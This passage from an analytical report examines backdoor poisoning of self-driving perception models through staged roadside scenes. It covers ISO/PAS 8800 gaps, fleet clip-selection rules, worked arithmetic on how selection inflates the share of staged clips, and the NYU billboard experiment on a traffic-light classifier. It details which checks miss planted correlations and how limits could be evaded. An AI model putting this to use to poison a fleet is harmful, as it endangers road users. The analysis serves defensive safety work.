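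The findings then become dataset requirements, which must address the insufficiencies and specify countermeasures. The manufacturer must be able to trace each dataset requirement to an AI safety requirement. For the ribbon clips, the trace would show that they are in the dataset because the model missed half-hidden signs, so an auditor would find them well justified.

Verification then checks the dataset against its requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. *Dataset Safety* illustrates verification with invented requirements. One calls for at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails. Another allows pedestrians to be at most 70% hidden, so a pedestrian who is 70.1% hidden fails. Such tests catch gaps and careless processing, but the attacker's clips would pass because they are complete and correctly annotated.

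For maintenance, the paper recommends monitoring for data shifts, for example by measuring the statistical distance between new inputs and a reference set. A few dozen ribbons spread over several towns would hardly change this distance. A burst of recordings from a single junction might change it if the developer computed the distance per region.

### The BSI traffic-sign example

Hawkins applies the PAS to a component that finds traffic signs in camera images for a self-driving vehicle in the UK. He starts from vehicle-level safety requirements. Within 80 metres, the component must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A third requirement limits false detections, which he says a tree or an advertising board could cause. He combines the three into one requirement that mean average precision, a measure of detection quality, be at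 least 0.90 across conditions that include rain, fog, glare, darkness, and damaged or partly hidden signs.

He then derives data requirements under four criteria:

- Relevance: the images have to resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, and the signs have to be signs found on UK roads.
- Accuracy: each bounding box (the rectangle that an annotator draws around a sign) must contain the whole sign, even where something hides part of it.
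- Balance: the dataset needs equal numbers of samples for every type of sign.
- Completeness: the dataset has to represent every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The example dataset contains about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes. To validate it against the requirements, the developers compare the two cameras and remove signs that do not apply in the UK. They train the labellers and check a random sample of the boxes. Images of wildlife warnings are scarce, so they merge those classes into one. They also discard surplus speed-limit signs and add synthetic images of heavy rain, which is scarce too.

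These checks are sensible, and each compares the data with a description of the road that the developers wrote beforehand. Hawkins covers a single pass through the life cycle and does not show what happens when recordings from customers' cars arrive later. A developer would then have to apply the same checks to data recorded in circumstances it did not choose.

### Which provisions would catch staged data

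Staged data could mislead in three ways. A scene might fool the labeller into marking a printed picture of a stop sign on a wall as a real one. Many recordings might come from one place and give it too much weight. Or correctly labelled, varied scenes might contain a planted correlation, such as the ribbon. The table gives the likely result for each, judging from the requirements as Hawkins and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describe them.

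| Provision | Wrong label | Many clips from one place | Correct label, planted ribbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Only if the sign is not a UK design | No | No |
| Accuracy, with random checks | Probably | No | No |
| Balance between sign types | No | Only if someone also counts by place | No |
| Completeness | No | No | No |
| Independence of training and test data | No | Partly | Rarely |
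| Dataset safety analysis | Probably | Probably | Only if someone asks what else the clips share |
| Traceability to safety requirements | No | No | No |
| Verification of the trained model | If the errors lower accuracy | If accuracy falls elsewhere | Only if test images contain the ribbon |

Random checks work well against wrong labels if the sample is large enough, but Hawkins does not give a sample size. If 81 staged clips all had wrong labels, reviewers checking a random 5% of all labels would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. At 1%, the chance falls to about 56%. However, a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake, so the reviewer may correct it without investigating further.

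Relevance checks were designed to detect data from the wrong camera or country. A staged scene passes these checks easily because the manufacturer's own cars film it on the roads where they drive.

Independence is one of nine dataset safety properties in the PAS, which also include accuracy, completeness, integrity and representativeness. It means that information must not leak from one dataset into another. *Dataset Safety* gives the example of consecutive frames from one video ending up in both the training and the test set. It also cites a study of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, that found the same streets in both sets. Performance fell significantly once the researchers separated the sets by location. If ribbon clips were in the test set too, a model that relied on ribbons would score better. Separating the sets by location prevents this when the staged clips come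 from one junction, but the ribbons in the example hang in several towns, so clips of them would probably end up in both sets.

In the BSI example, whether the classifier receives only the sign or the whole image could matter more than any of the data requirements. Hawkins describes the component as first drawing a box around each sign and then classifying the contents of the box. With that design, a ribbon tied lower down on the post would not be part of the classifier's input. But the model he then uses, YOLO ("you only look once"), finds and classifies objects in a single pass over the image, so surroundings outside the box can influence the result. Something that covers part of the sign would be inside the box in either design.

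### Absence of unintended functionality

One requirement that Hawkins restates is that verification must provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and evidence for confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality and properties". The second part applies almost literally to a backdoor, because a model that misreads stop signs when a ribbon is present has an unintended function.

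ISO 26262 sets the same requirement for ordinary software, where engineers can meet it by reading the code and measuring which lines their tests run. A line that no test reaches and no requirement explains is suspicious. A neural network's learned behavior is not written in lines of code that engineers can check this way. *Dataset Safety* lists the limits of coverage measures and errors from spurious correlations among the open problems in verifying AI systems.

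The test methods that Hawkins names also come from ISO 26262. Engineers analyse the requirements, divide inputs into classes that the system should treat alike, test at the limits of permitted values, and use experience to guess likely errors. The first three methods start from what the developers have specified, which does not include ribbons. Error guessing could find the ribbon if somebody thought of it, but guesses tend to follow past failures. *Dataset Safety* gives the example of mistaking shadows for obstacles.

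In the BSI example, people who took no part in development create the verification dataset. They add extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. They also increase the haze until the model fails, and the selected model keeps its required precision up to a perturbation of 0.5. This independence protects against developers' blind spots, but it doesn't help much if the independent team draws its images from the same field recordings or from roads without ribbons.

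An average error rate also hides the problem, because an attacker chooses where the failures happen. If a ribbon hung at one stop sign in 10,000 and the model failed there every time, the share of correctly read frames would drop by about 0.01 percentage points, too little to detect by checking against a 95% requirement.

Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft has more promising tools, with headings for verifying feature selection and for attention or saliency maps. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. On a ribbon clip, it might mark the post as well as the sign. A developer could also digitally remove recurring objects from newly added clips and check whether the answers change. This test would need to cover only the new data. Because the annex is informative, the manufacturer would choose which of these tools to use, if any.

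### Whether rare cases favour an attacker

The requirements for balance and completeness lead developers to seek out rare scenes. Hawkins notes that the samples that matter most for safety are often hard to obtain and rare in data gathered during normal use. A manufacturer that ignored them would build a car that fails in those conditions.

The completeness requirement in his example is very demanding. His list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there would be more than 74,000 combinations, but the whole dataset has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations are not viable and the developers merge some of the classes, but many of the remaining combinations would still have one image or none. Anyone who supplies an example of a severely damaged, half-hidden sign in heavy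 rain would therefore be filling a gap in the developer's dataset.

An attacker's cue can also hide in the obscuration category. The list records whether 10% or 50% of a sign is covered, but not what covers it, so the completeness check does not distinguish a branch from a sticker or a scarf. If all the images in one cell show the same scarf, the cell still counts as full, although the model may have learned to recognise the scarf rather than a partly covered sign.

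Giving each class the same number of images has a similar effect. With about 1,200 images per class, a few dozen staged clips make up several per cent of their class, though they are a negligible part of the whole dataset. Merging scarce classes, as the developers do with the wildlife warnings, dilutes such clips somewhat.

However, neither requirement obliges developers to fill gaps with field data. In the BSI example, the developers used generative AI to make synthetic images of the missing rain and checked random samples for accuracy. An outsider cannot add examples to rare cells that a developer fills itself. A developer is vulnerable if it asks its fleet for data to fill every gap. Requiring the examples in a rare cell to come from several places, dates and kinds of obstruction would make them more laborious to stage, and would improve the data even without an attacker.

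### Poisoning and security in the text and the commentary

The free parts of the PAS do not mention poisoning, malicious data or cybersecurity. ISO's introduction lists five related publications, but not ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard. The long subsection on dataset safety analysis might still discuss manipulation, as might the passage on "robust learning" in the draft of Annex G, since researchers use that term for training that withstands bad or hostile data.

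Integrity sounds the closest to security of the nine properties. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* interprets it as controls against corrupted data and processing errors, which a clip of a staged scene would pass.

Commentary on the PAS has so far been more about safety than security. Hawkins limits his example to errors from functional insufficiencies and assumes that other work covers hardware failures and systematic faults. He does not discuss attackers. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, an April 2025 survey, found that the car industry had not yet adopted the data-driven, iterative assurance processes then gaining ground in general AI standards. *Safety integrity framework* observes that the PAS moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to data and tooling. This would seem to make data security more important, though its comment on the PAS does not draw that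 conclusion.

*Dataset Safety*, written by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, comes closest to the subject of this report but leaves it to future research. It calls for datasets to be protected against adversarial attacks and unauthorised changes through access control, encryption, secure transmission and threat modelling. Most of these measures protect files that already exist. Threat modelling could also cover the roadside if the people doing it considered an attacker who places a physical object there, such as a ribbon.

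ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. The published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 has no such exclusion, although the PAS builds on the older standard. Clips that train a model to make a false association are a dataset insufficiency regardless of who arranged them. A manufacturer could therefore examine the ribbon clips under Clause 11 without first deciding whether it was under attack.

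## How fleets choose which recordings to train on

The public parts and summaries of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 don't specify which recordings a manufacturer must collect from its fleet. Developers decide that themselves, and they have to discard nearly everything. Tesla's cars alone generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers the company. An attacker who ties ribbons to give-way signs needs developers to keep recordings of those signs. Developers' published descriptions of their selection suggest that this is less unlikely than it sounds, because they mostly keep mistakes and unusual scenes.

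### What makes a car save a clip

Upload rules differ in what the car compares a scene with. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, separate rules that use only the recording *x* from rules that also use the dataset *D* that the developer already has:

*T*₁(*x*) ∈ {true, false}

*T*₂(*D*, *x*) ∈ ℝ

A rule of the form *T*₁ returns yes or no. It may apply a threshold to a raw signal, as crash recorders do with sudden deceleration. It may also trigger when a model detects a certain kind of object, or when a model's prediction differs from what happened. A rule of the form *T*₂ returns a number, which is high when the dataset contains little that resembles the recording.

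The most detailed public description of a *T*₁ rule is a Tesla patent, Karpathy's *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2025). Tesla applied for it in 2019, when Andrej Karpathy was its head of AI, and received the European patent in May 2025. Tesla might use the design, but the patent does not establish that its cars do.

In one of the patent's examples, the developer wants more pictures of tyres lying on the road. It trains a small classifier on perhaps 100 or 1,000 examples. To save computing power, the classifier takes its input from a middle layer of the car's own driving network instead of from the raw image. The developer sends the classifier to the cars over the air, and they can start collecting within minutes. The classifier gives each scene a score between −1 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 and certain other conditions hold, the car uploads the images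 with the place, time, speed and braking. The other conditions may be that the driver has just switched off automated driving, braked, or turned the wheel beyond a set angle. A person or a more accurate model then checks whether the images show a tyre, and the developer labels them and retrains.

A classifier that starts from so few examples could learn a cue that many of them share. If 100 of its 1,000 starting pictures of half-hidden signs contained a yellow ribbon, the classifier might score signs with ribbons higher and select more of them.

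Karpathy also describes a server that counts how many cars have uploaded recordings from the same place under the same rule. Once the count passes a set number, the server can instruct any nearby car to send images, even if that car's classifier gave a low score. This is meant to capture an object, such as an obstruction on a slip road, from more angles. Cars would send extra images of a staged obstruction in the same way.

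Developers also run new models in customers' cars in shadow mode, where the model makes predictions without controlling the car. The car saves a recording when a prediction proves wrong or differs from what the driver did. The photograph of a lorry on a billboard, from the earlier example, could trigger a recording even with driver assistance switched off, because the model would predict braking while the driver carried on. In a car with several sensors, a rule can instead save recordings when the sensors' readings conflict. At the billboard, the camera model would detect a lorry while the radar found no vehicle in the lane. Developers can also choose which recordings people label by how uncertain the current model is about them (active learning), and attackers can target this selection directly.

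### Tesla's data engine

Karpathy gave the best-known account of a fleet loop in a 2021 talk at the computer vision conference CVPR. By then, Tesla's engineers had written 221 upload rules, called triggers, by hand, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. They ran a model silently in the cars, observed its predictions and adjusted the rules. They turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the dataset, retrained the model and started again. After seven rounds they had a million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects. The labels came from human annotators, the radar that Tesla was then removing from new cars, and neural networks too large to run in a car.

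Many of Tesla's rules for choosing recordings looked for discrepancies in the predicted position, speed and acceleration of surrounding objects, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). Tesla sent a retrained network back to the cars, again in shadow mode, only after it had passed an evaluation and a set of tests.

One of Tesla's searches closely resembles the ribbon example. Autopilot had trouble with stop signs partly hidden by foliage, and engineers noticed this partly because the boxes the model drew around the signs flickered. They trained a detector for hidden stop signs on images they already had, sent it to the fleet and asked for similar images. The cars returned tens of thousands, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI. Anyone who bent a branch across a stop sign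 at that time would have supplied what the engineers had requested. But 100 staged clips among 10,000 or more would have made up at most 1% of the returns, and the attacker would have had to guess when the search was running.

Outsiders who examined Tesla's cars found a similar system. A hacker known as Green told IEEE Spectrum, for *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard*, that a car takes a "snapshot" when it crashes or meets conditions that engineers have set. The car uploads the snapshot over Wi-Fi and then deletes its own copy.

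Tesla has since changed what it trains. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, described a single neural network that takes in camera images and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. He named three ways to find useful recordings for it: explicit upload rules, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened.

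A network of this kind can learn from what human drivers did in each clip, without anyone labelling the objects. That changes one of the attacker's eight conditions. The attacker now needs drivers who react in the needed way, rather than an annotator who gives the needed label. Drivers reliably react that way if the scene is real. For example, careful drivers slow down and yield at a half-hidden give-way sign with a ribbon on its post. Every such clip shows correct driving, but the network may still connect the yielding with the ribbon.

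In a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) warned that a network could wrongly treat shaking tree branches as the reason to brake. He mainly proposed more and better-chosen fleet data, which works against accidental correlations because they differ from place to place. A correlation that someone has planted in many places would be harder to remove this way.

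He also argued in 2025 that rare scenes are valuable because "you can't stage this that easily", meaning that Tesla would have to match the positions and speeds of all the vehicles to recreate them. An attacker who wanted to stage a car spinning into a barrier would face the same difficulty, but one who only had to tie a ribbon to a post or rent a billboard would not.

### Waymo and other developers in 2025 and 2026

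Waymo's cars mostly drive themselves, so the company relies less on human drivers for training examples. In December 2025, Waymo said it generates better alternatives to the driving flagged by its Critic and trains on those. It tests the retrained model in a simulator and releases it only after a safety review. If a staged scene made a Waymo car brake unnecessarily, the training example would probably show the car driving on smoothly with the attacker's object still in view.

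Waymo's later *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the Critic processes millions of road miles a week. It also lists feedback from riders and communities as a source of flagged events. If a complaint about a car's behaviour at a certain corner led an engineer to pull the recording, an outsider might not need to guess an upload rule. Waymo does not explain how it checks such reports.

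Waymo also has defences that act after training. A separate system in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and the car can compare what it sees with detailed maps. If a poisoned model ignored a stop sign, the car could still find the sign on its map, though a temporary sign might not be there yet.

Motional, another developer of driverless cars, looks for mistakes by processing its recordings a second time. Motional's *Technically Speaking Scenario Mining* describes how a larger labelling system on the company's servers finds the objects in a recording, and engineers compare the result with what the car detected on the road. Everything the car missed goes into a dedicated training set, which engineers can search by the objects' attributes. This method would readily pick up half-hidden signs, but it would be less likely to pick up the lorry photograph,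 where the car detected something that wasn't there.

The chip maker NVIDIA sells other companies the tools for such loops. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Model Development* recommends curating fleet data and adding synthetic data to cover rare events. NVIDIA's model Alpamayo 2 Super can automatically label recordings with the reasons for a driving decision. NVIDIA claims that this shortens annotation from months to days, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis*. Faster annotation also leaves less time to discover that a recorded scene was staged.

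Mobileye, which makes cameras and driver-assistance systems, writes in *Driving the Long Tail* that if error falls as *N*^−α, where *N* is the number of training examples, α is often 1 in classical statistical learning but only about 0.05 to 0.1 for deep networks. Halving the error takes twice the data at α = 1 and 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the data at α = 0.1. Mobileye attributes the slow improvement to the long tail of rare events combined with uncertainty that no amount of data removes. For event frequencies that follow a power law with exponent β, it derives α = (β − 1)/(2β), which gives 0.1 when β = 1.25.

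With returns that low, ordinary driving adds almost nothing to a large dataset, so developers have a strong reason to search for rare clips instead. That search gives staged scenes more influence on training.

### The share of staged clips after selection

In an example with invented figures, a fleet meets 1,000,000 ordinary events, such as merges and junctions, in one collection period and uploads clips of 0.2% of them, or 2,000 clips. An attacker stages a scene that the fleet's cars encounter 200 times, which takes one day on a road with 20,000 vehicles a day if one in a hundred belongs to the fleet. Because the attacker designed the scene to make cars brake, the cars upload clips of half the encounters, 100 in all.

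Staged events make up 0.02% of what the fleet encountered, but staged clips make up 4.8% of the new batch (100 of 2,100). The increase comes from the difference between the two upload rates:

staged clips / ordinary clips = (staged events / ordinary events) × (staged upload rate / ordinary upload rate)

= (200 / 1,000,000) × (0.5 / 0.002) = 0.0002 × 250 = 0.05

The last factor grows as the rules filter out more ordinary driving. If the developer halved the ordinary upload rate to 0.1% and the staged scene still met the rules half the time, staged clips would make up 9.1% of the batch.

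The developer adds the 2,100 new clips to 102,900 older ones. The staged clips make up 0.1% of the resulting 105,000. If the training procedure draws new clips five times as often as old ones, the staged share rises to 500 in 113,400, or 0.44%. Such weighting is plausible, since NVIDIA described in 2021 how Tesla ran its network through a set of difficult clips repeatedly until it made no mistakes. Whether 0.44% is enough depends on the attack, and the share needed varies widely across backdoor experiments.

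The staged clips keep their extra weight only while they are new. If the developer collects another 2,000 clips in the next period and gives those the fivefold weight instead, the staged clips' share falls to about 0.09%. The attacker would have to keep the scene in place or hope that the first retrained model reaches the cars.

Staged clips are also far more diluted in a large fleet's data than in this example. If Tesla's million clips in 2021 had come equally from its seven rounds, each round would have had about 143,000, and a hundred staged clips would have made up 0.07% of a round, compared with 4.8% in the example. The example better fits a smaller developer, or a large one searching for a single rare situation.

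### What lowers the share

The following table varies the example. In every row, the developer has 102,900 older clips and 2,000 ordinary new ones.

| Case | Staged clips kept | Share of new batch | Share of training set | Share if new clips count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars upload half the staged events | 100 | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.44% |
| The server requests every clip from the place | 200 | 9.1% | 0.19% | 0.88% |
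| The attacker guesses the rules badly, and cars upload 5% | 10 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| At most five clips per place, scene at one place | 5 | 0.25% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| At most five clips per place, scene at 20 places | 100 | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.44% |
| Scene at 20 places, and reviewers remove half the staged clips | 50 | 2.4% | 0.05% | 0.22% |

Of these measures, a limit on clips per place is the strongest against an attacker who stages a scene once. It does nothing against 20 scenes with ten encounters each, because each place contributes only five clips, too few to reach the limit. However, staging 20 scenes takes 20 times the work and carries 20 times the risk of being seen.

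Karpathy's patent contains limits of this kind, mainly to avoid duplicates. A car might save a recording at most once every 30 minutes, or keep only the highest-scoring one from the same place within the last ten minutes. Each car applies both limits itself, so they seem to stop one car from sending repeats but not a hundred cars from each sending a recording of the same junction. An attacker who owned a car of the right make and drove it past the scene all day could send at most 48 clips under the 30-minute limit.

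A fleet-wide limit works only if the developer knows where each clip was recorded. According to Green, Tesla's snapshots always included the location after a crash, but only sometimes in other cases. Karpathy says that a developer may anonymise location data and may need the owner's consent to use it. Anonymising the data protects drivers' privacy but would make it harder to tell that 100 recordings show the same post.

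Developers remove near-duplicates anyway because, as Reis and colleagues note, many similar examples can make a model overfit. A rule of the form *T*₂ should do this automatically. The first clip of a ribboned sign scores high because the dataset has nothing like it, and once the developer has added it, the next one scores lower. This works only if the cars receive an updated description of the dataset in time. If each car scores novelty against last month's description, all 100 clips score high.

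Human review helps most when reviewers have a reason to ask how a scene came about, but they usually have another task. In the patent, the reviewer confirms that a clip matches the rule that selected it, so a clip of a half-hidden sign with a ribbon on its post would pass. In *DriveFoundry*, people also check labels that explain a driving decision by what is visible in the scene. Such a label would attribute the yielding to the sign and not to the ribbon, which might weaken the planted association, although the ribbon would still be in the images.

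Reviewers also see less than they once did. Reis and colleagues want cars to decide on the spot what to record, so that companies don't have to transmit and store the rest. Someone checking whether the ribbon was there last week would find no saved footage, even though the cars had filmed the sign many times.

Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that an update has not broken anything. Elluswamy gives the example of a clip in which the software drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. Tesla replays the clip with newer software and checks that the car keeps more distance. Such tests would catch a poisoned model that had become worse at known problems, but they would not catch a planted association with ribbons.

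Staged clips can also end up in the tests, where they would favour a model that relies on the ribbon. Karpathy describes dividing the uploaded recordings into training and validation data, and Tesla's engineers turned wrong predictions into tests. A developer could reduce the risk by testing on recordings older than the new training clips.

Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) found in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* that common defences largely failed against a backdoor planted through federated learning, where the developer has no clips to check.

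### Staged scenes on public roads

Outsiders have staged scenes in front of real fleets several times, though for protest or amusement. In July 2023, before a state regulator voted on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their paid services, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of the companies' robotaxis in San Francisco. The cars stopped until someone removed the cone. The group published videos of the method, and other people copied it.

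Later incidents were more violent. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo car in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025. A prank that year was closer to what an attacker would need. The software engineer Riley Walz reported that about 50 people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco and all ordered a Waymo at once. By his account, the cars arrived and queued, and Waymo eventually stopped offering rides in the immediate area until the next morning.

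In each case, outsiders staged a scene and got cars from a chosen fleet to encounter it, which is the first of the attacker's eight conditions. Walz's prank also suggests that robotaxis are easier to target than privately owned cars, because anyone with the app can order one to a chosen street. The cars probably recorded the scene too, which is the second condition, because a company would want to examine why a robotaxi stopped in traffic for no apparent reason.

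There is no public evidence that recordings of these events entered a training set or that the companies kept them out. Waymo's accounts of December 2025 and August 2026 do not mention cones, pranks or staged scenes. The companies may have had little use for the clips. Standing still is arguably correct with a cone on the bonnet, so Waymo would have had no better alternative to generate from the event. A company that wanted its cars to recognise the situation could have recreated it in its own car park.

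These incidents were also more visible than a poisoning attempt would be. Safe Street Rebel published its videos, staff had to go out and free the cars, and the companies knew within hours that people had caused the stops. That makes the recordings easy to exclude from training. A poisoning attempt would aim for a scene that makes cars brake briefly and then drive on, with no cone to remove and nobody filming. If anyone has tried this, the developer may have filed the clips as ordinary mistakes.

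## The billboard experiment: poisoning a traffic-light classifier through its surroundings

A staged clip that is selected for training matters only if the retrained model learns the association the attacker planted. Patel and colleagues at New York University tested this step in 2020, in what seems to be the first published experiment in which an attacker poisons a driving model only by changing what stands beside the road. They ran it entirely in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so it is better evidence about how such a model learns than about whether the attack would work on a real fleet.

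### Why the developer retrains

The model under attack takes an image from the car's camera and classifies the nearest traffic light as red, yellow or green. Patel and colleagues built it from ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They drove a simulated car around a town with 24 traffic lights, recorded 60 images a second and kept those taken within 35 metres of a light. This gave 10,400 images for each colour.

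After training, the classifier correctly classified 99.57% of test images from that town, but only 65.51% of those from a second town with 37 lights. A developer would respond by collecting images in the second town, having people label them and retraining the classifier. Retraining on clean images raised accuracy in the second town to 98.25%. The test images for this figure included billboards beside the lights, so billboards alone caused few errors in a classifier trained on clean data.

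### The bait and the switch

The attacker installs electronic billboards next to some of the second town's lights, or buys advertising space on existing ones. In the bait stage, while the developer's cars are collecting data, each billboard shows a dog when its light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. The lights work normally and the human labeller records every colour correctly.

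The switch stage begins once cars are using the retrained model. The attacker shows the cat at green, the fish at red and the dog at yellow, so a classifier that relies on the billboards will be wrong every time.

With this rotation, such a classifier would take green for red, red for yellow and yellow for green. It would never take red for green, the most dangerous mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Patel and colleagues describe a switch that shows the "green" picture at a red light, but this does not match their description of the test images. The experiment therefore measures how often the classifier errs, but not how often it takes red for green. An attacker could rotate the pictures the other way just as easily.

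### How far accuracy fell

The second town's training set had 12,400 images of each colour. Patel and colleagues varied how many of the 37 lights had a billboard during the bait stage and measured accuracy after the switch.

| Lights with billboards in training | Share of lights | Accuracy at the same lights | Accuracy at all lights | Accuracy at all lights, billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
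| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | same test | 35% |

The fourth column is the most useful to an attacker because it shows that the planted association spread to junctions that had no billboard during training. According to the paper's text, the billboards in this test stood in different places than in training, but the graph's caption labels the figures as accuracy at all locations. If the figures include the poisoned lights, accuracy at the other lights was up to about three points higher than shown. The text also lists three repetitions of the experiment and the caption five, but neither discrepancy changes the trend.

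Accuracy at the poisoned lights falls quickly at first, hardly changes between 9 and 18 lights, and then collapses when every light has a billboard. Accuracy at all lights still drops from 73% to 63% between 9 and 18, as more of them are poisoned. The collapse probably happens because the classifier has to learn the colours of the lights only while some lights have no billboard. With billboards at all 37 lights, it can classify every training image correctly without using the colour of the light. Its final accuracy of about 34% is close to that of guessing among three colours.

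Other pictures worked about as well. With a different set on the billboards and 18 lights poisoned, accuracy fell from 99.28% to 64%.

Developers sometimes retrain only the last layers of a network, which takes less compute and preserves more of what the network learned before. This weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 18 lights poisoned, accuracy at those lights was 73.7% after retraining the final convolution layer and the layers after it, about 21% of the parameters. It was 65.7% after retraining one more convolution layer, for a total of 42% of the parameters, and 62.4% after retraining the whole network. The earlier layers could apparently already extract enough visual detail to tell one billboard picture from another.

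### Why the network learns the billboard

Training rewards a model for predicting the label, whichever features the model uses to do so. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a camera inside the cab that films the dashboard as well as the road. The brake indicator is lit whenever the driver brakes, so a model trained to copy the driver may learn to brake only when the indicator is on and ignore the traffic light. Researchers call this causal confusion, or shortcut learning.

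That explains why a network can use the billboard, but in the experiment the lights predicted the labels just as well. The billboard has the advantage of size. In a simplified classifier, the light is a cue of strength 1, the billboard is a cue of strength 4, and the two agree in every training image. The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results, with both weights starting at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its cue, so the billboard's weight ends up four times as large as the light's. The billboard then contributes 4 × 4 = 16 times as much to the decision, so it determines the output when the two cues disagree. Images without a billboard correct this imbalance somewhat, because only the light's weight can reduce the error on them.

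Real networks can favour a large cue even when it is less reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, the same network design, on artificial images each containing a coloured square and a coloured circle. The square's colour indicated the correct class 90% of the time. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily the network can extract it. In further experiments with simpler networks, the bias towards available features grew with the number of layers. A billboard seen from 35 metres covers many more pixels than the lamp beside it, so it is the more available feature.

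*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that training statistics alone cannot separate a true cause from a correlation that holds in every environment, which is another reason more data of the same kind would not help. With 37 poisoned lights, the billboard is such a correlation. With three, the other 34 lights show that a billboard isn't necessary, but no training image shows a cat beside a green light, so the data doesn't rule out the billboard as a sufficient cue.

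### How few examples are enough

The intervention covered three of the 37 lights, and those three supplied about 8% of the images used for retraining. In the invented fleet example above, staged clips made up 0.1% of the training set, or 0.44% if the developer gave new clips extra weight. Patel and colleagues did not test shares that low.

Other experiments suggest that a low share of altered images may not protect the developer. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few images of one class in three standard sets of 50,000 or 60,000 small images. One to three altered images were enough for the network to connect the pattern with the class. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the effect.

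These results apply only partly to real billboards. Yang and colleagues counted the association as learned for a test image if adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of the class by more than a set margin, which was 10 percentage points for ten classes. A rise of that size can easily leave the classifier's answer unchanged. The pattern was also identical in every altered image, and the strongest one was random noise spread over the whole picture. A real billboard changes in size, angle and brightness as a car approaches, which should make the association harder to learn from a few examples. The researchers also found that adding random noise to the training images and penalising large weights each weakened the association. Both measures are simple, and many developers use them routinely.

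### What the simulation leaves out

Patel and colleagues assume that every image the car records near a light goes into the training set. A fleet's developer would first apply upload rules, select clips, remove near-duplicates and check the labels. At 60 images a second, the 37,200 images from the second town amount to little more than ten minutes of footage, or about 17 seconds per light. Removing near-duplicates would drastically reduce the number of images. In the experiment, it would reduce clean and poisoned images alike, so the poisoned share would remain about the same. In a real fleet, which films far more than 37 junctions, the staged junctions would lose the most images.

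The attacker also has to synchronise each billboard with its light, using a sensor or camera pointed at the light, even during a yellow phase of a few seconds. A fixed object such as a ribbon can't follow a changing light, but it can be paired with something that doesn't change, such as a type of road sign. This makes signs an easier target for someone without electronics.

The same attacker needs working billboards again once the retrained model is in the cars. They don't have to be in the same spots, because the association carried over to other junctions and survived a shift of a few metres. But they do have to show the pictures the model learned, and every misread light would then be next to a screen that somebody had rented.

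Patel and colleagues also don't report the poisoned classifiers' accuracy at lights without billboards, which a developer would check before release. A classifier that had learned to rely only on billboards would probably fail that check, so poisoning every light may be worse for the attacker than poisoning a few. The researchers didn't use the classifier to drive the car either. A car takes many images as it approaches a light and can combine the readings, which removes random mistakes. But the wrong picture stays on the billboard for the whole approach, so the readings could all be wrong in the same way.

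### What would carry over to a fleet

Correct labels don't protect against a planted association, and this is the experiment's result most likely to apply to other systems. The spread to other junctions probably applies too, since a developer would have no use for a model that didn't generalise between junctions.

Retraining on the second town's images alone is less typical. The fleet loops described earlier add new clips to the existing data. For a large developer, that data would include many junctions with ordinary advertising screens whose pictures do not change with the lights. This footage would teach the model to ignore screens in general, but it would not contain the attacker's particular pictures.

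The billboard's influence also depends on the model's design. ResNet18 assigned one label to the whole camera image. The billboard would have much less influence on a system that first finds the light and then classifies only the area around it. In a model that combines several cameras, the billboard may appear in more than one view, but so may the lights, and a large junction often has several lights showing the same colour. No one has published a test of the net effect of these differences.

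Developers would be more likely to collect the bait in a new city than in an established one. Upload rules that look for mistakes would miss most of it where cars already read the traffic lights correctly. In the experiment, the classifier misread about a third of the images from the second town before retraining, so such rules would have saved many of them. A robotaxi company that has just started driving in a new city is therefore closer to the experiment than one with a mature fleet, particularly if it collects everything there for the first few weeks.

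### Planted correlations in later driving research

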